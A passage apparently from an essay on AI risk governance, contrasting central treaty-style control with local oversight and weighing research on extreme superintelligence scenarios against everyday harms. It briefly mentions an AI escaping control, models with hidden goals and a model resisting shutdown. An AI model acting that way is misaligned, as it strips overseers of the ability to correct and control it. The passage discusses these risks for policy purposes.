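Kasirzadeh thinks her two types of risk also call for different kinds of government. Decisive risk may need strict central control, perhaps under a treaty like the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risk needs local bodies that watch for harm in their own areas. But a would-be dictator would want to take over any authority strong enough to control every superintelligence project. Her proposal to avoid connecting any one superintelligence to all essential services looks safer in this respect, because it would limit what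 an owner could do with the AI as well as what the AI could do if it escaped control.

Some critics argue that ordinary measures against human carelessness and malice would make special work on superintelligence almost unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. A method for detecting hidden goals in a model does little to help a loan applicant, and an audit of loan decisions won't reveal whether a model would resist being shut down. Governments and charities will therefore have to fund some separate work on each danger, even if they begin with measures that reduce both.
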